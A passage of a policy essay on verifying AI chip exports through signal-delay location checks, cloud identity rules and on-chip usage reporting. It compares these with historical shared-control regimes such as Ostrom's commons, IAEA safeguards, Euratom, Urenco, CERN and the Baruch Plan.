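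The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the US government is investigating a woman who had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for possibly helping to smuggle chips to China. Beijing denies that it tried to spy on Huang. The investigation does not establish that the woman, Huang or Nvidia took part in smuggling.

So there is good reason to think that diversion happens, but these sources do not support an estimate of how many chips are involved.

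### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A trusted server in a known place can check a chip's location by sending the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to estimate the chip's distance from the delay.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most five in each direction, so the chip is within about 1,000 km:

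maximum distance ≈ 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

The reply time gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance, because winding cables and busy equipment make a chip look farther away than it is. A smuggler can add delay but cannot make a distant chip look closer. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away and needs at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. Even a radio link, whose signals travel about 50% faster, would need 17 milliseconds. A reply after 30 milliseconds would be inconclusive, because it could come from Shenzhen or from a Singapore data centre with a slow connection.

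Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be inside every circle. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

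The test proves only that something holding the chip's key is inside the circle. If a smuggler could copy the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer while the chip worked in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that chips such as the H100 are probably too weakly protected against the installation of old firmware, so a secure system might need new chips. It expects this kind of location tracking to take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce it in about one. The estimates may differ partly because an agreement between states has to withstand a state's own engineers, whereas an export check is useful if it makes smuggling more expensive.

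Location checks work badly during shipping and storage because a chip in a crate cannot respond. An operator can also disconnect a chip, so a rule has to set how long a chip may go without responding before somebody investigates. A chip that never leaves Malaysia will also pass every check even if a customer in China is using it over the internet.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool

The draft Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*. A company could meet the tracking requirement with signals from the chips, inspections of its customers' facilities, or its own attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking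 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the Commerce Department accepts attestations alone, the law may add little except paperwork.

The act is also milder than the plan one of its sponsors, the Democratic congressman Bill Foster, described in 2025. Reuters reported that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft act excludes consumer hardware, does not require a kill switch, and postpones more intrusive features until after a feasibility study.

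In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called even these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

Nvidia itself largely undercut the objection on 30 November, when it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that the software can estimate a chip's location from the timing of messages between customers'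 systems and Nvidia's servers.

This shows that location checks can run on a large scale when customers cooperate, but catching smugglers is much harder. Customers install the software themselves, and a dishonest one could leave it off the chips it planned to sell. According to Nvidia, the software can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity and firmware only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the H200. Nvidia has not announced a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers that refuse.

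### Large data centres and training runs

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report large data centres. It covered clusters of chips that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. That speed is roughly the theoretical maximum of 100,000 Nvidia H100s. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, which ended both this requirement and the one to report large training runs.

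Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres in the country would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's government may soon know more about these data centres than the US government does.

A government could also look for unreported data centres by checking for heavy electricity use, or by using infrared cameras to detect their heat. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that power use alone doesn't show whether a data centre is training AI or running a climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often such methods raise false alarms.

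Cloud providers can see some of what their customers are doing, because they already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing. Software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but many of its alarms will be false if training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 50 of which are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag about 47 of the training runs and about 47 of the other jobs, so half its alarms will be false. Nobody has systematically tested whether the software still works on customers who disguise what they are doing.

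Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the secretaries of defence and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The work could include sharing information, joint testing and research, and technical help. This could give developers some of the intelligence they need to stop foreign spies stealing their models' weights. It may also teach officials a good deal about how large data centres operate. But as the research service describes it, the memorandum relies on cooperation and does not bring back the reporting duties.

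### Who is renting the chips?

Executive Order 14110 also called for identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud providers. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finalised them when Trump revoked the order.

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips rented them abroad. An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly mention renting, as the November 2026 rule does. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100s. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s would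 need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

The rule also covers a data centre's existing chips if their use changes. Operators that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its clients, including their indirect owners. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Avellar and Grunewald rate improved identity checks as moderately effective. These checks can expose a hidden owner before a sale, but they do not show what happens to the chips later.

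A customer might still avoid the limit by renting 500 chips from each of several unconnected providers. Egan and Heim propose that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This would work only within a single provider, so the providers or a government would have to combine their records to catch a customer who used several.

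The rule's legal basis is uncertain because BIS had earlier advised that export regulations did not cover such remote services. The June order against Anthropic has much the same problem. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered this kind of renting, which is hard to reconcile with its support for the bill. Nvidia has asked Congress to write the new rule into law, and the AI Overwatch Act contains provisions on remote access.

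### Inspection on site

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways to check exported chips. They give their top rating for effectiveness to data centre visits, where inspectors compare serial numbers in the building with those BIS has on record. They also rate these visits as invasive, and the visits take a lot of staff time.

Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5% of a large stock is missing and they choose 50 records at random, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1% is missing, the chance falls to 39%, and they would need to check about 300 records to be 95% sure of finding one. These odds hold only if inspectors can recognise a fake. The alleged trick with copied servers would fool anyone who only read the stickers, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test that machines work and to check the credentials of the people who show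 them around.

Video tours are cheaper, but an operator could stage them or fake the footage with AI. Another idea is to ask a customer, at short notice, to send back a few specific chips. A customer that had resold them would struggle to comply, and no inspector would have to travel. Nobody uses this method for export control yet, and honest customers would have to interrupt their work to remove the chips.

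A sensible arrangement would be to monitor most chips using signal delays and visit sites only when chips stop responding or give odd results. BIS could accredit private auditors to make some of these visits, but no accreditation system exists. Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites itself. It knows the technology better than BIS does, but has a commercial reason not to offend its customers.

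### Chips that report how they are used

A location check cannot show whether a chip is training a model. Some researchers therefore want chips to produce signed records of how they are used, which outsiders could verify. The signed records that chips produce today, called attestations, mostly confirm that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs for counting a chip's operations. The cheapest would adapt counters already in the H100. Engineers designed those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify the count.

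Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks a licence and reduces an allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of those on an H100. The number of blocks makes the system harder to disable all at once, but each one is physically exposed to tampering.

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. The processor would monitor the chip's inputs and outputs. It could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below a compute limit, without revealing the model or the data. It could also enforce rules set by the chip's owner or a group of states. But a flaw in this processor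 could defeat the whole system, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much the design would slow the chip down.

These designs are a long way from use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the chips, which would then take four more years to spread widely enough. If serious work began now, the chips would be widespread enough some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers software changes as well as custom hardware, with a trade-off between security and speed of deployment. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

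Any feature that can stop a chip also poses a serious security risk, because attackers who stole the keys that control it could shut down data centres that hospitals and banks depend on. A feature that only reports information is less dangerous, but it still gives attackers another piece of software to break into. The draft Chip Security Act, as CSIS describes it, would require the Commerce Secretary to ensure that the required mechanisms did not create exploitable weaknesses. That would be hard for a small agency to check.

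### Commercial secrecy and foreign distrust

Even honest companies have reasons to dislike these checks. A leaked purchase register would show competitors how quickly a developer was expanding. Detailed chip-hour records could reveal when it started a new model and how often its training runs failed. A government rarely needs that much detail. To enforce export controls, it needs to know which country a chip is in, and to apply a threshold on computing use, it needs a customer's total. Collecting only those facts would remove much of the commercial risk.

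The privacy problem also depends on how many chips a customer rents. A company that rents hundreds of advanced chips can reasonably expect questions about who owns it. Applying the same checks to every student who rents one chip for an afternoon would collect a lot of personal information and probably detect very few weapons programmes.

Foreign distrust is harder to deal with. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the worry that buyers will turn away from American technology if they think it monitors them. The worry has some basis, because Fleet Intelligence sends information about customers' machines to an American company, and the US government can use that information in audits. According to TechSpot, Nvidia has responded that the software only monitors chips and cannot disable them. Nvidia has also published the code for the part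 that customers install, so they can see what it sends, but not what happens to the information afterwards.

CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that chips already transmit data such as temperature and power use, so a location check adds little. The technical point is fair, but a foreign ministry may care more about who can demand the data than about how much is sent. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that he supported measures against smugglers but worried about "vilifying an entire region". He also said his company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

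His answer suggests a reasonable bargain, in which buyers accept a location check in return for faster licences. It would be easier to accept if an independent body in the buyer's country ran the servers and told Washington only whether each chip was still where it should be. Washington would have to trust that body, but it would get regular checks on far more chips than BIS could visit.

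## How have states shared control of physical resources?

Farmers have run joint checks on pasture and water for centuries, and states have run them on uranium and plutonium since the 1950s. Joint checks on chips would be new, such as a body that checked exported chips for both Washington and the buyer's government. These arrangements can be compared by what the members share, who owns it, how its use is checked, and what happens after a breach.

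### Pasture, water and Ostrom's principles

Common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, are hard to fence off, and one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Each user gains by taking a little more, while all of them bear the damage. Many scholars, including the ecologist Garrett Hardin in a 1968 essay, concluded that users would ruin such a resource unless the state controlled it or split it into private property.

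The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases that contradicted this. One was Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps where families own their fields and hay meadows privately but graze their cows on a shared mountain pasture in summer. The village owns the pasture, and an outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to use the pasture. In 1517 the villagers limited each family to the number of cows it could feed through the winter.

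Neighbours could check that a family was following the rule without measuring how much grass its cows ate, because they could see how much hay the family had and how many cows it sent up the mountain. The rule also stopped people from buying extra cows in spring, fattening them on shared grass and selling them in autumn. A local official could fine families that sent too many cows, and he kept half of each fine, which gave him a good reason to check.

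Törbel and similar places inspired the eight "design principles" in Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, according to Agrarian Trust's *Ostrom's Eight Design Principles for a Successfully Managed Commons*. Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University first asked which specific rules worked best, but they found that successful communities had very different rules and that the features they shared were more general.

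Twenty years later, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles against 91 studies, which contained 77 detailed cases. For each case they recorded whether a principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split each of three principles in two. The totals in the table vary because many cases lacked information on some principles.

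| Ostrom's principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Rules on use fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. What users get is in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
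| 4a. Monitors watch the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply nearby | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Outside authorities let users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Local groups work within larger organisations | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

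Every principle was associated with success more often than not, and the association was strongest for having monitors who answer to the users. Two forests in Nepal show why this could matter. In one, villagers hired, paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no role in hiring or supervising them, and people were starting to take too much timber.

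These figures show correlations with success and don't establish its causes. One study of 95 forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after a forest had already deteriorated. Researchers also chose which cases to write about. And a community that satisfies one principle may well satisfy several others, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one.

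Most of the criticism that Cox and colleagues found came from theoretical papers. Some critics think the boundary principle is too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for example, have overlapping grazing areas and negotiate access as needed. Others point out that powerful people can take over a village assembly that looks democratic on paper. Neither objection refutes Ostrom's main finding. Ostrom (2009) restated it modestly in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, saying that users can often build enough trust to solve these problems and that private property enforced by outside authorities is not always necessary or best.

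All this evidence comes from communities that share a forest or canal. Countries are a harder case because they cannot see inside each other's facilities. The nuclear inspection system is meant to make up for this.

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they can share in peaceful nuclear technology. The material still belongs to governments and companies. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept these inspections, but they offer the agency a list of plants, and it chooses which ones to inspect.

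The agency calls its checks "safeguards", though they have nothing to do with the model safeguards that limit a chatbot. The glossary published by the IAEA (2022) describes the main steps:

1. A government tells the agency about a new plant as soon as it decides to build it, and the agency studies the design.
2. The agency divides the plant into "material balance areas", zones in which people can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays.
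3. The operator measures the material, records every movement and periodically takes stock. The government sends the accounts to the agency.
4. Inspectors compare these accounts with the plant's own records and work out how much material should be there. They then count and weigh containers, take radiation readings and send samples to a laboratory.
5. Between visits, seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has moved anything.
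6. The agency calculates how much material the accounts cannot explain, and asks whether measurement error is a plausible reason.

The calculation in the last step is called material accountancy:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a fuel plant starts a period with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 30 kg and ships 25 kg. It should then have 125 kg, but the stocktaking finds only 124.2 kg:

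120 + 30 − 25 − 124.2 = 0.8 kg

The missing 0.8 kg is a tenth of the 8 kg that the agency treats as a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The plutonium may still be in the plant, since powders and liquids stick to pipes and filters, and measurements are imprecise. At a plant that makes plutonium fuel, the agency expects a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.5%, or about 0.6 kg on 125 kg. Chance alone would produce a discrepancy of at least 0.8 kg, in either direction, in about one period in five.

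Accounting for nuclear material is easier at most reactors, because the fuel comes in separate units that inspectors can count. Any discrepancy is a sign of a mistake or wrongdoing. Inspectors still have to check that nobody has swapped a real fuel unit for a dummy.

Accountancy is least reliable at big plants that handle material in bulk. The agency expects a typical error of 1% at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. A large commercial plant may handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so an annual balance would have a typical error of 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity of 8 kg. To have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the agency would need a typical error of no more than about 2.4 kg. The plant could then handle only about 240 kg between stocktakings. Large plants therefore need more frequent balances as well as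 cameras and seals.

A thief could also take 0.8 kg a month for ten months. Each month's discrepancy could pass for measurement error, so the agency adds the discrepancies together. If the monthly errors are independent and typically 0.6 kg, their total over ten months would typically be about 2 kg, and a total of 8 kg would be very hard to explain by chance. But a scale that always read slightly wrong could produce the same pattern, which is one reason inspectors test the operator's instruments as well as the material.

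How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into parts for a bomb. The agency estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used fuel, and three to twelve months for the low-enriched uranium that most power plants use. If inspectors came monthly, a government that took plutonium metal the day after a visit could make the parts before the next one. The 8 kg figure and the agency's other numerical goals are based on advice from 1977 that the advisers offered only as provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

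If a country breaks the rules, the IAEA's Board of Governors can suspend technical help to that country and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. A country can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspectors can warn other governments early, but cannot make them act.

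### What Iraq exposed, and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had been checking the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had also been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of this work took place close to sites the agency was inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995).

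Undeclared material was a different problem from measurement error, because Iraq could have accounted for every kilogram it declared while leaving other material out of the accounts. Iraq's agreement with the agency covered all its peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, so the agency had some legal basis for looking further. But the agency's routine inspections concentrated on declared plants, and it had few ways to find out about undeclared ones.

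The next year, the case of North Korea showed that accounts can still help to expose a secret. Inspectors found that evidence from samples did not fit the government's declaration, and that it was hiding how much nuclear material it had already produced. In Iraq, by contrast, the secret work had mostly left no trace in anything the agency was measuring.

In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency began a programme to check whether a country's declarations were complete as well as correct. It could make some of the necessary changes under its existing powers, but it needed governments' consent for the rest. In 1997 it therefore adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which each country can choose to accept.

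Besides its stocks, a country that accepts the protocol has to declare its uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites, and research related to making nuclear fuel, even if the research uses no nuclear material. It also has to declare exports of specialised goods, such as very pure graphite for reactors if more than 30 tonnes go to one country in a year. Someone building a secret reactor would have trouble avoiding every activity that must be declared.

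Inspectors can visit many of these places, usually with 24 hours' notice. During a visit to a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building with two hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust, because tiny particles may reveal work that has left no visible trace.

Openness can also save a country and the agency money. If the agency finds no sign of undeclared activity, it can conclude that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and then reduce routine inspections at some plants. It first reached this conclusion about a country in 1999.

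The protocol is a big improvement, but it works best in countries that have decided to cooperate. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. Even a country that has accepted it can hide something, and the IAEA acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance.

### Euratom's ownership of nuclear fuel

The IAEA inspects material that belongs to others. Six European countries went further in 1957, when they founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Under Article 86 of its treaty, the Community owns all the plutonium and enriched uranium that its members produce or import, as long as the material is subject to Euratom inspection. This excludes military material, so France could build nuclear weapons without giving the Community ownership of them.

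But Article 87 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives whoever properly holds the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption". The holder must accept inspection, follow health and safety rules, and respect the right of Euratom's supply agency to buy material first. A power company that buys enriched uranium can therefore use it in its reactor almost as an owner could.

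The treaty requires Euratom both to exercise this right of ownership and to ensure that nobody diverts nuclear material from its intended use. Inspections probably prevent more misuse than ownership does, since holding legal title does not reveal whether material is missing. But Community ownership makes it easier to justify taking material from a company that breaks the rules.

Euratom also has a wider range of penalties than the IAEA. The European Commission can warn a company, withdraw financial or technical help, put it under outside management for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. In 1990 it put a German fuel maker, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside management for breaking the rules. These penalties follow Ostrom's fifth principle better than anything the IAEA can impose. Euratom can impose them because the company's own government has agreed in advance to let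 it act directly against the company.

### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo because they wanted to sell reactor fuel together without spreading the technology used to make it. All three were developing gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to increase the share of the type of uranium that reactors need. The same machines can make uranium for bombs.

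The *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), a treaty published by the UK government, separates political control from day-to-day business. A Joint Committee with one representative from each of the three governments decides unanimously on secrecy rules, inspections and any export of the technology, and it can give the joint companies binding orders. So if two governments wanted to sell centrifuges to another country, the third could block the sale.

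The business became Urenco, which builds and runs enrichment plants. According to Urenco's *Governance* page, the Joint Committee has no part in daily operations. The British and Dutch governments each ultimately own a third of the company, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the remaining third. The German government is not a shareholder, but it has the same vote on the committee as the other two governments.

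The treaty also bars members from using centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government that wants to start new commercial research must offer it to the joint company first, and can go ahead alone only if the company does not accept within four months. The same rule then applies to the results.

Members get a reliable supply of fuel in return. The company must try to meet every order from the three countries, and it must fill an order if the customer's country pays for any new capacity that the other partners will not fund. Without this promise, a country might fear that its partners would cut off its fuel, which would give it a good reason to build its own plant.

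The treaty is weaker on what happens after a breach, and it sets no fines. A dispute goes first to the Joint Committee, then to the governments, and then to arbitration unless another member objects on security grounds, so the most sensitive disputes might never reach a neutral judge. A member could leave after ten years, with one year's notice, but the rules on secrecy and on keeping the technology out of weapons programmes remain in force until the members agree on replacements.

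The arrangement has lasted more than fifty years and has expanded. The United States joined a similar treaty in 1992, before Urenco built a plant there. France joined one in 2005 so that the predecessor of the French company Orano could become a part-owner of Urenco's centrifuge business. European competition officials insisted that the two companies remain rivals in selling enriched uranium, so they share the machines but not commercially sensitive information about their plants.

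But Urenco's technology still leaked. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch firm that supplied the project. He took what he learned from secret centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where it helped the country build nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Joint Committee could veto an official export, but it could not stop an employee from taking designs home. A design is much easier to take unnoticed than a shipment of uranium, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

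### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

A country can also reduce its dependence on others by building its own enrichment plant, but that plant might one day make material for bombs. The IAEA's fuel bank is meant to remove one reason for building one. The agency owns and controls the bank's 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which it keeps at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan. The reserve is modest and, according to the IAEA, suitable for making fuel for a typical power reactor.

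The IAEA's board approved the fuel bank in December 2010. Donors including the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and a non-profit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, contributed $150 million to set it up and run it for 20 years. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation* reports that Kazakhstan also contributed by hosting it.

A country can apply to the bank as a last resort, if exceptional circumstances have interrupted a power plant's fuel supply and the country cannot get fuel from the market, another government or any other source. It must also have a full inspection agreement with the IAEA and be complying with it, as AsiaNews (2015) reported. The agency's director general decides whether the country meets criteria the board has already approved, and keeps the board informed. This design is sensible because the board does not have to hold a political vote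 on each request.

The main consequence of a breach is that the country cannot use the fuel bank. The agency can inspect the stock in Kazakhstan under its agreements with that country (IAEA, 2017). Once fuel leaves the bank, inspectors can check it in the country that receives it.

The Ulba plant reported that nobody had asked for any of the fuel since the bank began operating in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank can still be useful as insurance, but it is hard to find evidence that it has persuaded any country to give up enrichment. It can do little to dissuade a government that wants an enrichment plant for prestige or for the ability to build a bomb.

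### What CERN shares

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shares much more than Urenco does. Its members jointly fund particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone, and each contributes broadly in proportion to its national income. CERN itself owns the main machines. Its governing council gives each member country one vote.

The biggest difference is that CERN must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The convention that created it in 1954 sets this requirement and also rules out work for military purposes. Committees of scientists decide which experiments can use the machines, and other physicists can then examine the published results. Because the results are public, CERN doesn't need to track copies of papers or stop visiting scientists from taking home what they have learned.

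A two-thirds vote of the member countries can expel a member that fails in its basic duties. The council can also end cooperation with outsiders. For example, it let its agreements with Russia expire in November 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

CERN shows that countries, including political rivals, can share a very expensive machine for decades. It is much weaker evidence that they can share dangerous technology. Its members could agree to publish everything because a new measurement of a particle does not help anyone build a weapon. If Urenco had adopted CERN's rules, it would have had to publish its centrifuge designs.

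### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published by a group of American officials and scientists in March 1946, made the most ambitious proposal for sharing control of nuclear technology. It argued that inspectors alone could not keep up with countries that were free to run their own nuclear plants. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry, including uranium mines and enrichment plants. If a government then seized a plant, everyone would know at once and have time to respond.

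Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added "swift and sure" punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the new control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would first ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy their stocks within three months, and arrangements for control could follow. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto.

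Each order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while only the United States had the bomb. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. A more gradual exchange might have reduced this problem, but neither side trusted the other enough to work one out.

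The veto caused a similar dispute. Washington saw little point in a rule that a violator could block. But most UN members were then friendly to the United States, so Moscow expected to lose any vote on punishment. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved very little because the plan needed Soviet agreement to work.

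Stalin would probably have rejected the plan even without Baruch's additions, which some of the American officials behind the original report thought were a mistake. He had already ordered a major effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet test took place four years later. Both governments would have had to stake their security on an institution that did not yet exist, and Americans were unlikely to trust untested inspections enough to give up their monopoly on the bomb.

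### What the working regimes have in common

| Regime | What members share | Who owns it | How they check its use | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Törbel pasture | Summer grazing | The village | Neighbours and an official can count cows | Fines |
| IAEA inspections | Peaceful technology and early warning of misuse | Governments and companies keep their material | Accounts, measurements, seals and visits | Report to the Security Council |
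| Euratom | A common system of supply and inspection | The Community, though holders can use the material freely | Inspectors check companies directly | Penalties from a warning to loss of material |
| Urenco | Centrifuge technology and control of its export | Two governments and two utilities own the company | Joint Committee, Euratom and the IAEA | Negotiation, then arbitration unless a member objects on security grounds |
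| IAEA fuel bank | Emergency reactor fuel | The IAEA | Conditions before delivery, inspections afterwards | No fuel for a country that breaks its inspection agreement |
| CERN | Accelerators and results | CERN | Scientific committees and publication | Possible loss of membership |

Törbel and the nuclear regimes both rely on something that people can count. The villagers counted cows to protect the grass, and the IAEA weighs plutonium to guard against bombs. CERN did not need such a measure because it did not have to keep its results from anyone. Urenco had the most trouble guarding designs, which are much harder to count than uranium.

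Members also get something they would lose by leaving, such as grazing rights, fuel or time on an accelerator. This is close to Ostrom's idea that what users get should match what they contribute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits that idea less well, because countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections that the five nuclear-weapon states can largely avoid. Most countries have agreed to this bargain, but a government that values a bomb more than trade and technical help has much less reason to stay.

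Checks work best when inspectors neither rely entirely on the operator's word nor demand every secret. If a plant has a commercially sensitive process, for example, the IAEA can draw a special material balance area around that step. Inspectors then measure the material that goes in and comes out without seeing how the process works. The company has less reason to resist such a check, and rivals learn less from it.

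The regimes that worked also started with demands that their most powerful members could accept. Euratom exempted military material, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons while they negotiated about disarmament. These are serious compromises, and countries without nuclear weapons have good reason to resent the second. But the Baruch Plan combined proposals on ownership, inspection, disarmament and punishment, and none of them was adopted.

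Finally, discovering a breach is most useful when there is still time to respond. A village can send extra cows home before they ruin the pasture. Someone who diverts used reactor fuel still needs one to three months to make parts for a bomb, so other governments have at least a little time to act. But once Khan had taken the stolen centrifuge designs to Pakistan, no inspector could bring them back.

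## What changes when the shared resource is a capability?

Khan could steal centrifuge designs without anything going missing. Some parts of a frontier AI system can leak in the same way, while others are easy to count. Economists call a resource rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep people out. Bread is both, and an ordinary radio broadcast is neither. Common-pool resources, such as fisheries, are rival but only weakly excludable.

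| Part of the system | Does one use leave less for others? | Can the holder keep people out? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes, though buyers may resell them |
| Electricity | Yes, within what the local grid can deliver | Yes |
| Testers with security clearances | Yes; each can study only a few models at a time | Yes |
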